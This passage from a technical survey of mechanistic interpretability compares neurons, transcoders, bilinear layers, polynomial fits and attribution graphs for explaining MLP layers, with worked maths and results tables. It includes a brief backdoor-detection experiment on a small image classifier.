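They also varied a single neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions. In most cases this alone changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

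The single-neuron result is more convincing because it covers the whole set of questions. In the Dallas case, the researchers chose neurons based on their descriptions and picked one multiplier for each group, so some agreement between labels and effects was likely. The diagram also omits the other 234 neurons. Still, a model without any kind of "Texas" step would be unlikely to switch to other states' capitals when the researchers change the chosen neurons.

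### Neurons compared with learned features

Ameisen and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion about neurons in 2025, when they compared neurons with transcoders, which are wide layers trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output using few active features. For the neuron baseline, they set activations below a threshold to zero and tried a range of thresholds. Transcoders had substantially lower reconstruction error for a given number of active units and did substantially better in two automated tests of interpretability. In graphs built from transcoders, identified units also accounted for more of the influence on the output, and unexplained error for less.

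The two findings are compatible because the two groups measured different things. Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on one task and measured how few were enough to perform it. Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons by the size of their activations and measured how well people could interpret them and how well they could replace the layer on ordinary text. A neuron with a small activation may be crucial for choosing a verb, while reproducing the layer's output may require thousands of small activations that don't affect the verb. Arora and colleagues point out that the 2025 comparison didn't include neurons selected with gradients.

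Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, brought the two approaches closer together. They studied gated neurons. With a large positive gate input $g$ and a linear input $u$, such a neuron's output is close to

$$g\,u = \tfrac14\big[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\big].$$

A strongly positive output therefore requires a large $u+g$, and a strongly negative one requires a large $g-u$. These two quantities measure the input along different directions, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign of the output. They then kept only the strongest units on each token, typically about 50.

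At first, they confirmed the earlier result. In Gemma 3 4B, the surviving neurons reproduced the layer's output worse than its average would have. But training one matrix to correct their summed output was enough to bring the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did. Much of the neurons' apparent failure was thus an error that a linear map could repair. The full comparison is mixed:

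| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Reproducing the MLP layer's output | Transcoders better |
| Preserving the model's predictions | Neurons better, with the trained matrix |
| Readability of the strongest activations | About equal |
| Readability across all activation levels | Transcoders better |
| Classifying texts with a few units | Neurons equal or better |
| Units that respond to a given two-word phrase | Transcoders better |

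The last test was a search for units that respond to 1,500 common two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. The neurons still separated texts with the phrase from texts without it almost perfectly, so a high score on a classification test doesn't mean a unit represents the concept.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are copies of neurons. In the late layers of most models they tested, about half of all feature activations came from features that read and write nearly the same directions as a single neuron. These copies were more likely than other features to reappear when they trained the transcoder again from a different random start.

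They suggest that the remaining features may largely be artifacts of training, but their own counts leave room for doubt. In their largest transcoder, with a million features, about 22,000 features reappeared in a second run, and more than half of those were not copies of neurons. Some of the features that aren't copies look useful. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in one layer, and transcoder features that combine two to four neurons respond more specifically to the colour. Polysemantic neurons are therefore a problem, but mostly at weaker activations and in earlier layers.

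### Training models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept neurons as the units of analysis and changed the model instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

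The activation function remains, but it is less of an obstacle when a neuron has few inputs. A neuron with four inputs has only 16 subsets of inputs, few enough for a researcher to list, compared with 8,192 for a neuron in the first block of GPT-2 small.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that removes as many units as possible while keeping the error low, with removed units fixed at their average value. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicts code equally well.

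The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP layer produce two signals. One is positive after any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The parts of this circuit have only 41 connections in the whole model, including these nine.

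Researchers used another circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Increasing the total size while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. The method can't directly explain the large dense models that people use. Training a sparse model to match a dense one might make this possible, but Gao and colleagues report only preliminary results.

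### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

A small, readable circuit can still misrepresent the model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful* (2026), Drori repeated the experiment with simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. He then made up a nonsense task, in which the model should continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The pruning method found a circuit of about 30 units that did this more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible version, with "he" and "she", had about 10 units.

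Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun refers to the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, but many circuits were almost always wrong because they used a method that the model doesn't.

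This problem may be less serious for the neuron circuits in Llama. Drori trained a mask to make the circuit succeed and set the removed units to zero, whereas Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effects and held the removed ones at their averages. Drori expects graphs based on such estimates to be more faithful. But a commenter on his article suspects that recent work on neurons has a similar flaw, because ablating very many units can remove important ones whose effects cancel out. Neither tested this. Running the circuits on sentences outside the four templates would be a good first test.

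### What a neuron does on all other inputs

Even a faithful circuit describes its neurons only on the task's inputs. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for descriptions of single MLP weights, rather than whole neurons, that hold on all of a model's usual text. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to identify those places from the nearby tokens. The description passed if restoring the weight only at the places the program identified undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

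They repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted only the weights that passed reliably:

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

These are probably underestimates, because the programs can't refer to meaning or to distant context. But the programs describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. In the model of Gao and colleagues, which is one of the most readable available, a neuron seems at first to detect numbers. Its nine input weights have separate roles, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, so "detects numbers" is an incomplete description of it.

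The formula for a neuron in Llama is known exactly and applies to every input, but researchers don't yet know what its gate and linear inputs measure in terms of the text. The labels in the Dallas circuit come mostly from each neuron's strongest activations, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are harder to interpret at weaker activations. A researcher who knows that a neuron helps produce "Austin" therefore can't yet predict what it will do in a recipe or a line of code.

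## Bilinear layers and polynomial approximations

A model's designers can leave out the activation function instead of trying to explain it. A gated linear unit without one is a bilinear layer, $W_{\text{out}}\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big)$. It still multiplies features, so it can compute an AND, but its output is a sum of terms that a researcher can calculate from the weights. Small language models with bilinear layers predict text almost as well as ordinary ones, and researchers can interpret parts of them. However, the number of terms grows rapidly with depth, and deployed models generally keep the activation function.

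### Expanding a bilinear neuron into pairs of paths

In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) proposed bilinear layers as a way to extend path expansion to MLPs. He pointed out that explaining a ReLU layer by its gates is circular, because the only general way to find the gates is to run the layer. A bilinear layer instead multiplies $Vx$ by $Wx$, which is linear in the input and expands into paths like any pre-activation.

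The two-token model from earlier shows how this works. Give it a bilinear neuron with gate vector (1, −1) and linear input vector (1, 0). The three paths contribute −1, 3 and −1 to the gate input, and 0, 1.5 and −0.5 to the linear input. Multiplying every gate contribution by every linear one gives nine terms:

| Gate contribution | × 0 (direct, from B) | × 1.5 (head, from A) | × −0.5 (head, from B) |
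|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (direct, from B) | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 (head, from A) | 0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 (head, from B) | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The terms add up to 1, the neuron's output. If we group them by token, A alone contributes 4.5, B alone contributes 1, and their interaction contributes −4.5. The neuron isn't additive, but all of its interactions are between pairs. With 13 contributions, 91 numbers are enough (one for each contribution by itself and one for each of the 78 pairs), instead of one for each of the 8,192 subsets, as with a ReLU neuron.

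Sharkey wrote out this expansion for a whole one-layer transformer. As in an attention-only model, the terms consist of fixed matrices and attention weights, so the expansion still needs frozen attention.

### From weights to eigenvectors

A layer has thousands of neurons, but a researcher often cares about only one direction $u$ in its output, such as the direction that raises the logit of a certain token. Let $w_k$ and $v_k$ be the gate and linear input vectors of neuron $k$, and $p_k$ its output vector. The layer's output along $u$ is

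$$\sum_k (u^T p_k)(w_k^T x)(v_k^T x) = x^T Q\, x, \qquad Q = \sum_k (u^T p_k)\, w_k v_k^T.$$

The matrix $Q$ contains only weights, and each entry $Q_{ij}$ gives the strength of the product $x_i x_j$. Since $x_i x_j$ and $x_j x_i$ are the same number, only the sum $Q_{ij} + Q_{ji}$ matters. We can therefore replace $Q$ by the symmetric matrix $\tfrac12(Q + Q^T)$ without changing the output. A real symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ of length 1 and real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so

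$$x^T Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (e_i^T x)^2.$$

Each term reads one direction of the input, squares the reading and multiplies it by a constant. No term involves two different eigenvectors.

For the product $x_1 x_2$, the symmetric matrix is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue $+\tfrac12$, and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue $-\tfrac12$. The product is therefore the difference of two squares already used for gated neurons:

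$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, both squares equal ¼ and cancel. If both inputs are 1, the first square is 1 and the second is 0. Their difference is the AND of the two inputs, computed by cancellation instead of a threshold.

Squaring also removes the sign, so a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$. Biases restore the distinction by adding linear terms:

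$$(Wx + b)\odot(Vx + c) = Wx \odot Vx + c \odot Wx + b \odot Vx + b \odot c.$$

### What the eigenvectors show

Pearce and colleagues first applied the decomposition to classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing photos, each with a single bilinear layer. They took one output direction per class and displayed the eigenvectors as images. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. A negative eigenvector responds to an upward curve at the top right, which a 5 lacks. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit barely changed accuracy, and the top eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

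The images were this clear only when the researchers added noise to the training data. Without noise, the eigenvectors put weight on pixels near the edge of the image that are almost always blank, which is a sign of overfitting. Both decompositions are exact, so an exact decomposition doesn't guarantee that a layer is readable.

In another test, Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on a task whose rule was already known. The network had to output "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1, or that picture with black and white reversed. Other researchers had worked out this rule from an ordinary network, with considerable effort and a hint. The bilinear network had a single large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector looked like the target picture. However, the task suits the method unusually well, because an eigenvector's contribution depends on the square of its dot product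 with the input, which is the same for a pattern and its negative.

The eigenvectors can also be used to fool the model. Using only the weights, the researchers built patterns that, when added to images of digits, made the network report a digit the researchers had chosen. These patterns lowered accuracy much more than the same patterns with their pixels shuffled.

For language, they trained a six-layer transformer with about 33 million parameters on simple children's stories, and used SAEs to find features at the input and output of its MLP layers. One output feature activates on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes words such as "good". Its strongest interactions pair a feature for negation with features that promote negative words such as "bad". Neither kind interacts much with itself, so the output feature needs both. The matrix $Q$ has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66,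 which work as in the $x_1 x_2$ example. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the squares cancel. Adding a negation feature makes the activation of the positive eigenvector larger than that of the negative one.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also looked at output features more generally, in this model and two others with 162 and 335 million parameters. With two eigenvectors, they could predict most features' activations with a correlation above 0.75. They computed the correlation only on tokens where the feature was active, so it doesn't show that two eigenvectors can predict when a feature turns on.

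The result also depends on how long the SAE is trained. Training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but hardly changed its reconstruction error. Longer training may bring the features closer to what the layer computes. The method still doesn't interpret a deep language model from its weights alone, because the output directions come from SAEs trained on text.

### The cost of removing the activation function

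Bilinear layers have performed nearly as well as SwiGLU in small language models:

| Comparison | Bilinear loss | SwiGLU loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shazeer, filling in missing text | 1.648 | 1.636 |
| Pearce and colleagues, same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.321 |
| Pearce and colleagues, same training time | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The largest of these gaps corresponds to 1.6% higher perplexity. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models of about 500 million parameters on web text to a loss of 3.0. Models with bilinear layers needed about as much data as those with SwiGLU layers. Also replacing the attention softmax with a product of two linear attention patterns required about 4% more data. The variants did much worse in smaller models, which Riggs attributes to training settings tuned for the standard design. All of these experiments used models much smaller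 than deployed ones.

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, found a larger gap on clothing photos, with 84.6% accuracy for a bilinear network and 86.8% for SwiGLU. As a compromise, they proposed an activation function that is roughly linear near zero and levels off for large inputs. It closed most of the gap, and the most important eigenvectors closely resembled those of a bilinear network. But they ignored the activation function when computing these eigenvectors, so the squares no longer add up to the layer's output.

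Further training may be enough to make a pretrained model's gated layers bilinear, although *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) says that getting a bilinear layer requires training from scratch because deployed models use gated layers with activation functions. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model, by lowering the $\beta$ in its Swish function from 1 to 0, where the function is linear. They lowered it gradually over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher (about 5% higher perplexity) than that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept its activation function.

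This is a small difference for a conversion that used roughly 0.01% as much text as the original training. But the converted TinyLlama may predict text about as well by different means, and nobody has shown that its circuits match the original's. A researcher who wants to use a converted model to explain why a particular deployed model gave an answer would still have to check that the relevant circuits match.

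### Degree doubles with every layer

The output of one bilinear layer is a polynomial of degree 2. A second layer multiplies two such polynomials, which gives degree 4, and $L$ layers give degree $2^L$, or 4,096 for twelve layers. Residual connections add terms of lower degree but don't reduce the maximum.

With a residual stream of width 768, a quadratic has 295,296 different products of two coordinates for each output. After two layers there are about 15 billion products of four coordinates, and after three about $3\times10^{18}$ products of eight. Attention makes this worse, because ordinary attention isn't a polynomial unless a researcher freezes the attention weights, and the bilinear attention that Riggs used has degree 5. A block with both bilinear attention and a quadratic MLP layer therefore multiplies the degree by ten.

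In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier paper on the same method, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) analyzed multi-layer networks backwards from the last layer. They decomposed that layer into eigenvectors, then treated each eigenvector as an output direction of the layer before it and decomposed that layer too. In a two-layer digit classifier of width 300, this produces 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each digit.

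Each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer, and most of the other eigenvectors hardly mattered. For the digit 6, sharp strokes specific to a 6 counted in favour, while vague shapes resembling a 6 counted against. The researchers suggest that this helps the network reject other digits that look a bit like a 6. But even if two eigenvectors per step were enough, 12 layers would produce 4,096 chains, and ten per step would produce a trillion. The researchers doubt that the full decomposition is useful for realistic models.

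Some questions about a deep polynomial don't require writing it out, because its layers have only as many weights as any other network's. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, showed how to measure the similarity of two such models, $A$ and $B$, by working through the layers one at a time:

$$\mathrm{sim}(A, B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[A(x)\cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert B(x)\rVert^2}}.$$

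The method computes the averages over normally distributed inputs from the weights, without sampling. The score is 1 only if the two models compute the same function up to a positive factor.

To test it, they trained a one-layer classifier of house numbers and then added a backdoor, teaching it to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. They scored each measure by how sharply it separated versions of the model from before and after the change:

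| What the measure compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Polynomials | 0.24 |
| Polynomials, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but it requires knowing the trigger. The polynomial comparison showed that the model had changed and which answer the change affected, but not how the model recognizes the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also used the measure to follow the training of a two-layer language model, so some analysis of the whole network is possible even with more than one layer. They acknowledge that they demonstrated detecting changes more thoroughly than tracing them to components.

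### Fitting a polynomial to an existing layer

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) leaves the network unchanged and calculates the polynomial closest to it. The method assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance, so it can use formulas instead of sampling.

The linear case shows the idea. The least-squares matrix for a function $f$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(f(x), x)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}$, so the task is to find the covariance between each neuron's output and the inputs. If $y$ is the neuron's pre-activation and $\phi$ its activation function, Stein's lemma states that

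$$\mathrm{Cov}(\phi(y), x_j) = \mathbb{E}[\phi'(y)]\;\mathrm{Cov}(y, x_j).$$

The pre-activation is linear in $x$, so its covariance with the inputs is easy to compute. The only other quantity needed is the neuron's average slope, which for ReLU is the probability that the neuron is on. Combining the neurons gives the matrix $W_{\text{out}}\,D\,W_{\text{in}}$, where the diagonal of $D$ holds the average slopes. This is the average Jacobian, as in the earlier section on linear fits.

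For a quadratic fit, Belrose and Rigg add every product $x_k x_l$ as an extra input to the regression, which requires averages such as $\mathbb{E}[\phi(y)\,x_k x_l]$. To compute these, they split $x_k$ and $x_l$ each into a part that depends linearly on $y$ and a remainder independent of $y$, which again leaves only integrals over the single variable $y$. The same approach covers gated linear units.

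For one ReLU neuron whose pre-activation $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, the best quadratic is about $0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z^2$. How well such a fit works depends strongly on how often the neuron is on. Shifting the average pre-activation from 0 to −1.2 and then to −2 gives the following shares of explained variance:

| Neuron on | Best linear fit | Best quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs | 73% | 97% |
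| 12% of inputs | 30% | 72% |
| 2% of inputs | 9% | 35% |

A quadratic describes a neuron well if the neuron is active half the time, but poorly if it is rarely active. Neurons in trained language models tend to be rarely active. In the small GPT model of Shvetsov and colleagues, for example, most pre-activations were negative.

Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, and quadratic fits explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs. They measured this on artificial digits drawn from a mixture of normal distributions, one for each class, which imitates this dataset unusually well. A 28-by-28 image has over 300,000 pairwise products of pixels, too many to calculate the fits entirely in closed form, so they calculated a first version for simpler inputs and improved it by gradient descent.

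The approximations captured features that the ReLU network relies on. Removing the four most important directions of the linear fit from real images lowered the network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten brought it close to chance, although people could still recognize the digits.

There is little reason to expect a polynomial approximation to reach 95% in a language model. Language model activations are far from normally distributed, and a few tokens produce values hundreds of times larger than usual. In two layers of GPT-2 small, even polynomials of degree 7 explained little of the output on the most nonlinear tokens. A full quadratic fit to one MLP layer of that model would also have about 227 million coefficients, 48 times as many as the layer has weights.

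### Linear neurons with a sparse gate

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, also removed the activation function from the neurons, but kept a strong nonlinearity in the choice of which neurons to use. For each token, a gating network scores a large pool of neurons and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. If $S(x)$ is the selected set, the layer computes

$$\sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\; w^{\text{out}}_i \big(w^{\text{in}}_i\big)^T x.$$

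The score $g_i(x)$ is the dot product of the neuron's key with a query that is linear in $x$. Each selected neuron therefore multiplies two linear functions of $x$, as in a bilinear layer, and the only other nonlinearity is the selection of neurons. In the language-modelling experiments, each layer used 128 neurons per token, less than 0.1% of the pool in the largest models. Two successive layers then have about 16,000 neuron-to-neuron paths on a token. Llama 3.1 8B, with 14,336 neurons per layer, has about 206 million such paths, or 48 million if we count only the neurons needed to keep 99% of its accuracy.

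Schug compared the design with GELU, SwiGLU and two mixture-of-experts layers at four training budgets, using models of up to 4 billion parameters. It achieved competitive perplexity at every budget. Adding an activation function to the neurons made a 1.2-billion-parameter model worse:

| Activation function on the neurons | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 18.2 |
| Swish | 20.6 |
| GELU | 20.8 |
| ReLU | 21.1 |

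So making a layer readable doesn't have to make the model worse at predicting text. However, the comparison holds the number of arithmetic operations equal, and current hardware runs dense layers more efficiently, so training a model with readable layers could still take longer.

Schug trained a four-layer model on children's stories and compared the gate values for different tokens to see what the gates do. The values were similar among names, among punctuation marks, and among forms of "to be". In the third layer, the closest matches for "dog" included other animals, but "wore" had no close match, and its nearest neighbours seemed unrelated to it.

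He then tested whether the gates carry facts, using prompts such as "The turtle was", which the model should continue with "slow". He ran the prompt with gate values taken from a prompt about a different noun and measured how far the prediction moved towards that noun's adjective. The effect was moderate, and it was larger when he swapped the gates at the noun than at "was", which suggests that the model retrieves the fact when it processes the noun. Swapping the gates in all four layers had a much larger effect than swapping them in any single layer.

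This model is linear and expands exactly into paths when its gates, attention weights, and normalization divisors are held fixed. Its gates are also easier to study than those of an ordinary MLP, because there are few of them per token and similar tokens often share them. But knowing that "dog" and "cat" select similar neurons doesn't explain which properties of the input led to the selection. Each neuron's score expands into paths, but whether the neuron is selected also depends on the scores of all the neurons it competes with, just as an attention weight depends on the scores of other positions.

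## Trained replacements for MLP layers: transcoders and mixtures of linear maps

To trace circuits through a model that keeps its activation functions, researchers usually train a second network to imitate the MLP layers and study that network instead. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls these replacements the dominant remedy for MLP layers whose neurons each respond to unrelated things. With attention and normalization frozen, the paths between a replacement's features are linear, so a researcher can list what contributed to each feature. But the largest published replacements leave roughly 10% to 30% of the MLP layers' output unexplained, and even an accurate replacement can compute that output differently from the original layers.

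### How a transcoder is trained

A transcoder is a wide MLP layer that learns to reproduce another MLP layer's output from the same input. Researchers call its hidden units features. Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to the input, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the output:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + c.$$

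Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders by minimizing

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the error in reproducing the layer's output. The second penalizes activity, which keeps most features at zero on any given token. The transcoder has to be wide because each feature is rarely active. For example, in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) used transcoders with 24,576 features for the MLP layers of GPT-2 small, which have 3,072 neurons each.

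A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to imitate the MLP layer's computation rather than reconstruct its own input. This harder task doesn't seem to make its features less interpretable. In a blind comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues on one layer of Pythia-410M, 41 of 50 transcoder features had a recognizable pattern, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features.

### The weight of one connection

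Suppose transcoders replace all the MLP layers. The residual stream then contains the vector $z_i d_i$ for every active feature in the earlier layers. A later feature with encoder vector $e'$ computes its pre-activation from the dot product of $e'$ with the stream, so an earlier feature at the same position directly contributes

$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e').$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the input. The dot product contains only weights, so a researcher can compute it once for all inputs. Features at other positions contribute through attention heads. If position $t$ attends to position $s$ with weight $A_{ts}$, a feature active at $s$ contributes

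$$z_i\, A_{ts}\,(e'\cdot W_{OV}\, d_i).$$

For example, suppose a feature has activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 0.5), and a later feature has encoder vector (2, −2). The fixed factor is 2 − 1 = 1, so the direct contribution is 2 × 1 = 2. Suppose instead that the first feature is active at an earlier position, and the head from the two-token model attends to that position with weight 3/4. Its matrix $W_{OV}$ turns (1, 0.5) into (1, −1), whose dot product with (2, −2) is 4. The contribution is then 2 × 3/4 × 4 = 6.

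SAE features on either side of a real MLP layer have no such fixed factor, because the slope between them changes with the input. If a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one input, a researcher can't infer from the slope whether English surnames would also activate it. With transcoders, the researcher can get a tentative answer from the fixed factors. Dunefsky and colleagues also took the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token embedding in GPT-2 small. For one feature in the first layer, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

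Transcoders still have an activation function, so contributions to a feature add up only before its ReLU, as they do for a neuron. In a model without gated units, the same formula holds between neurons, with a neuron's output vector in place of $d_i$ and a later neuron's input vector in place of $e'$. The advantage of transcoders is that far fewer units are active and each is usually easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues built the same kind of graph from neurons in Llama.

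The fixed factors are also less informative than they look. Ameisen and colleagues found large ones between features that are never active together, which therefore never affect the model. Such interference is hard to avoid when millions of features share one residual stream. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games. The researchers got more readable results by weighting the fixed factor $V_{ij}$ by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

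$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

This removes many irrelevant connections, but it can remove important negative ones too. If feature $i$ always silences feature $j$, the two are never active together, so their weighted connection is zero.

### Features that write to many layers

One transcoder per layer often produces long chains of nearly identical features, because models amplify the same information repeatedly. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path through seven features that all represented Copenhagen. To shorten such chains, they used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

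$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$. The activation function is JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The cross-layer transcoder represented all the Copenhagen features with features in the first layer. On a prompt of this type, its average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

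In a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features (18 times as many for a 36-layer model). Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU.

They trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest version for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. The largest for Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 active features.

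As with linear maps, the errors build up when the transcoder replaces every MLP layer at once. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary text. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small reached 59%.

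Image models lose accuracy in similar ways. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that a vision transformer stayed close to its original accuracy when transcoders replaced only late layers, but was less accurate when they replaced all layers at every position. In *DifFRACT* (2026), an image generator with all 32 MLPs replaced still produced the right composition and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed.

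### Error nodes

A replacement that disagrees with the original model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They record the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction at every layer and position, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

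The corrections guarantee this match, so it doesn't validate the features. The proportion of the result that comes from features rather than corrections is more informative.

An attribution graph shows this for one prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the possible next tokens and the corrections, which the researchers call error nodes. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

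$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; e_t\cdot\sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t} M_{\ell}\, d_s^{\,\ell}.$$

Feature $s$ writes the vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$ at layer $\ell$ per unit of activation. The matrix $M_\ell$ carries this vector to the position and layer where $t$ reads, along every route through attention heads and residual connections. Each $M_\ell$ is a path expansion like that of an attention-only model, with the divisors frozen. The weights of all edges into a feature, including those from error nodes, add up to its pre-activation. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there without an explanation.

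A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. On one prompt about completing an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from those to features that promote "DAG". Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds such graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

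### Two scores for a graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from features instead of error nodes. Both use the absolute values of the edge weights, rescaled so that the weights into each node add up to 1. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to token embeddings instead of error nodes.

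Suppose an output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% of its input from embeddings and 20% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For completeness, the output has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.9, which gives

$$\frac{1\times 0.9 + 0.9\times 0.8}{1 + 0.9} \approx 0.85.$$

A path that ends at an error node after several explained steps counts partially toward the completeness score but not toward the replacement score. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

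The difference in replacement scores probably comes mostly from path length. If errors contribute 20% at every step, a path of 2.3 steps keeps $0.80^{2.3}\approx 0.60$ of its influence. At 22% per step, a path of 3.7 steps keeps $0.78^{3.7}\approx 0.40$. These path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match to the scores is partly luck, but the calculation shows that shortening paths can raise the replacement score a lot without explaining any single step better.

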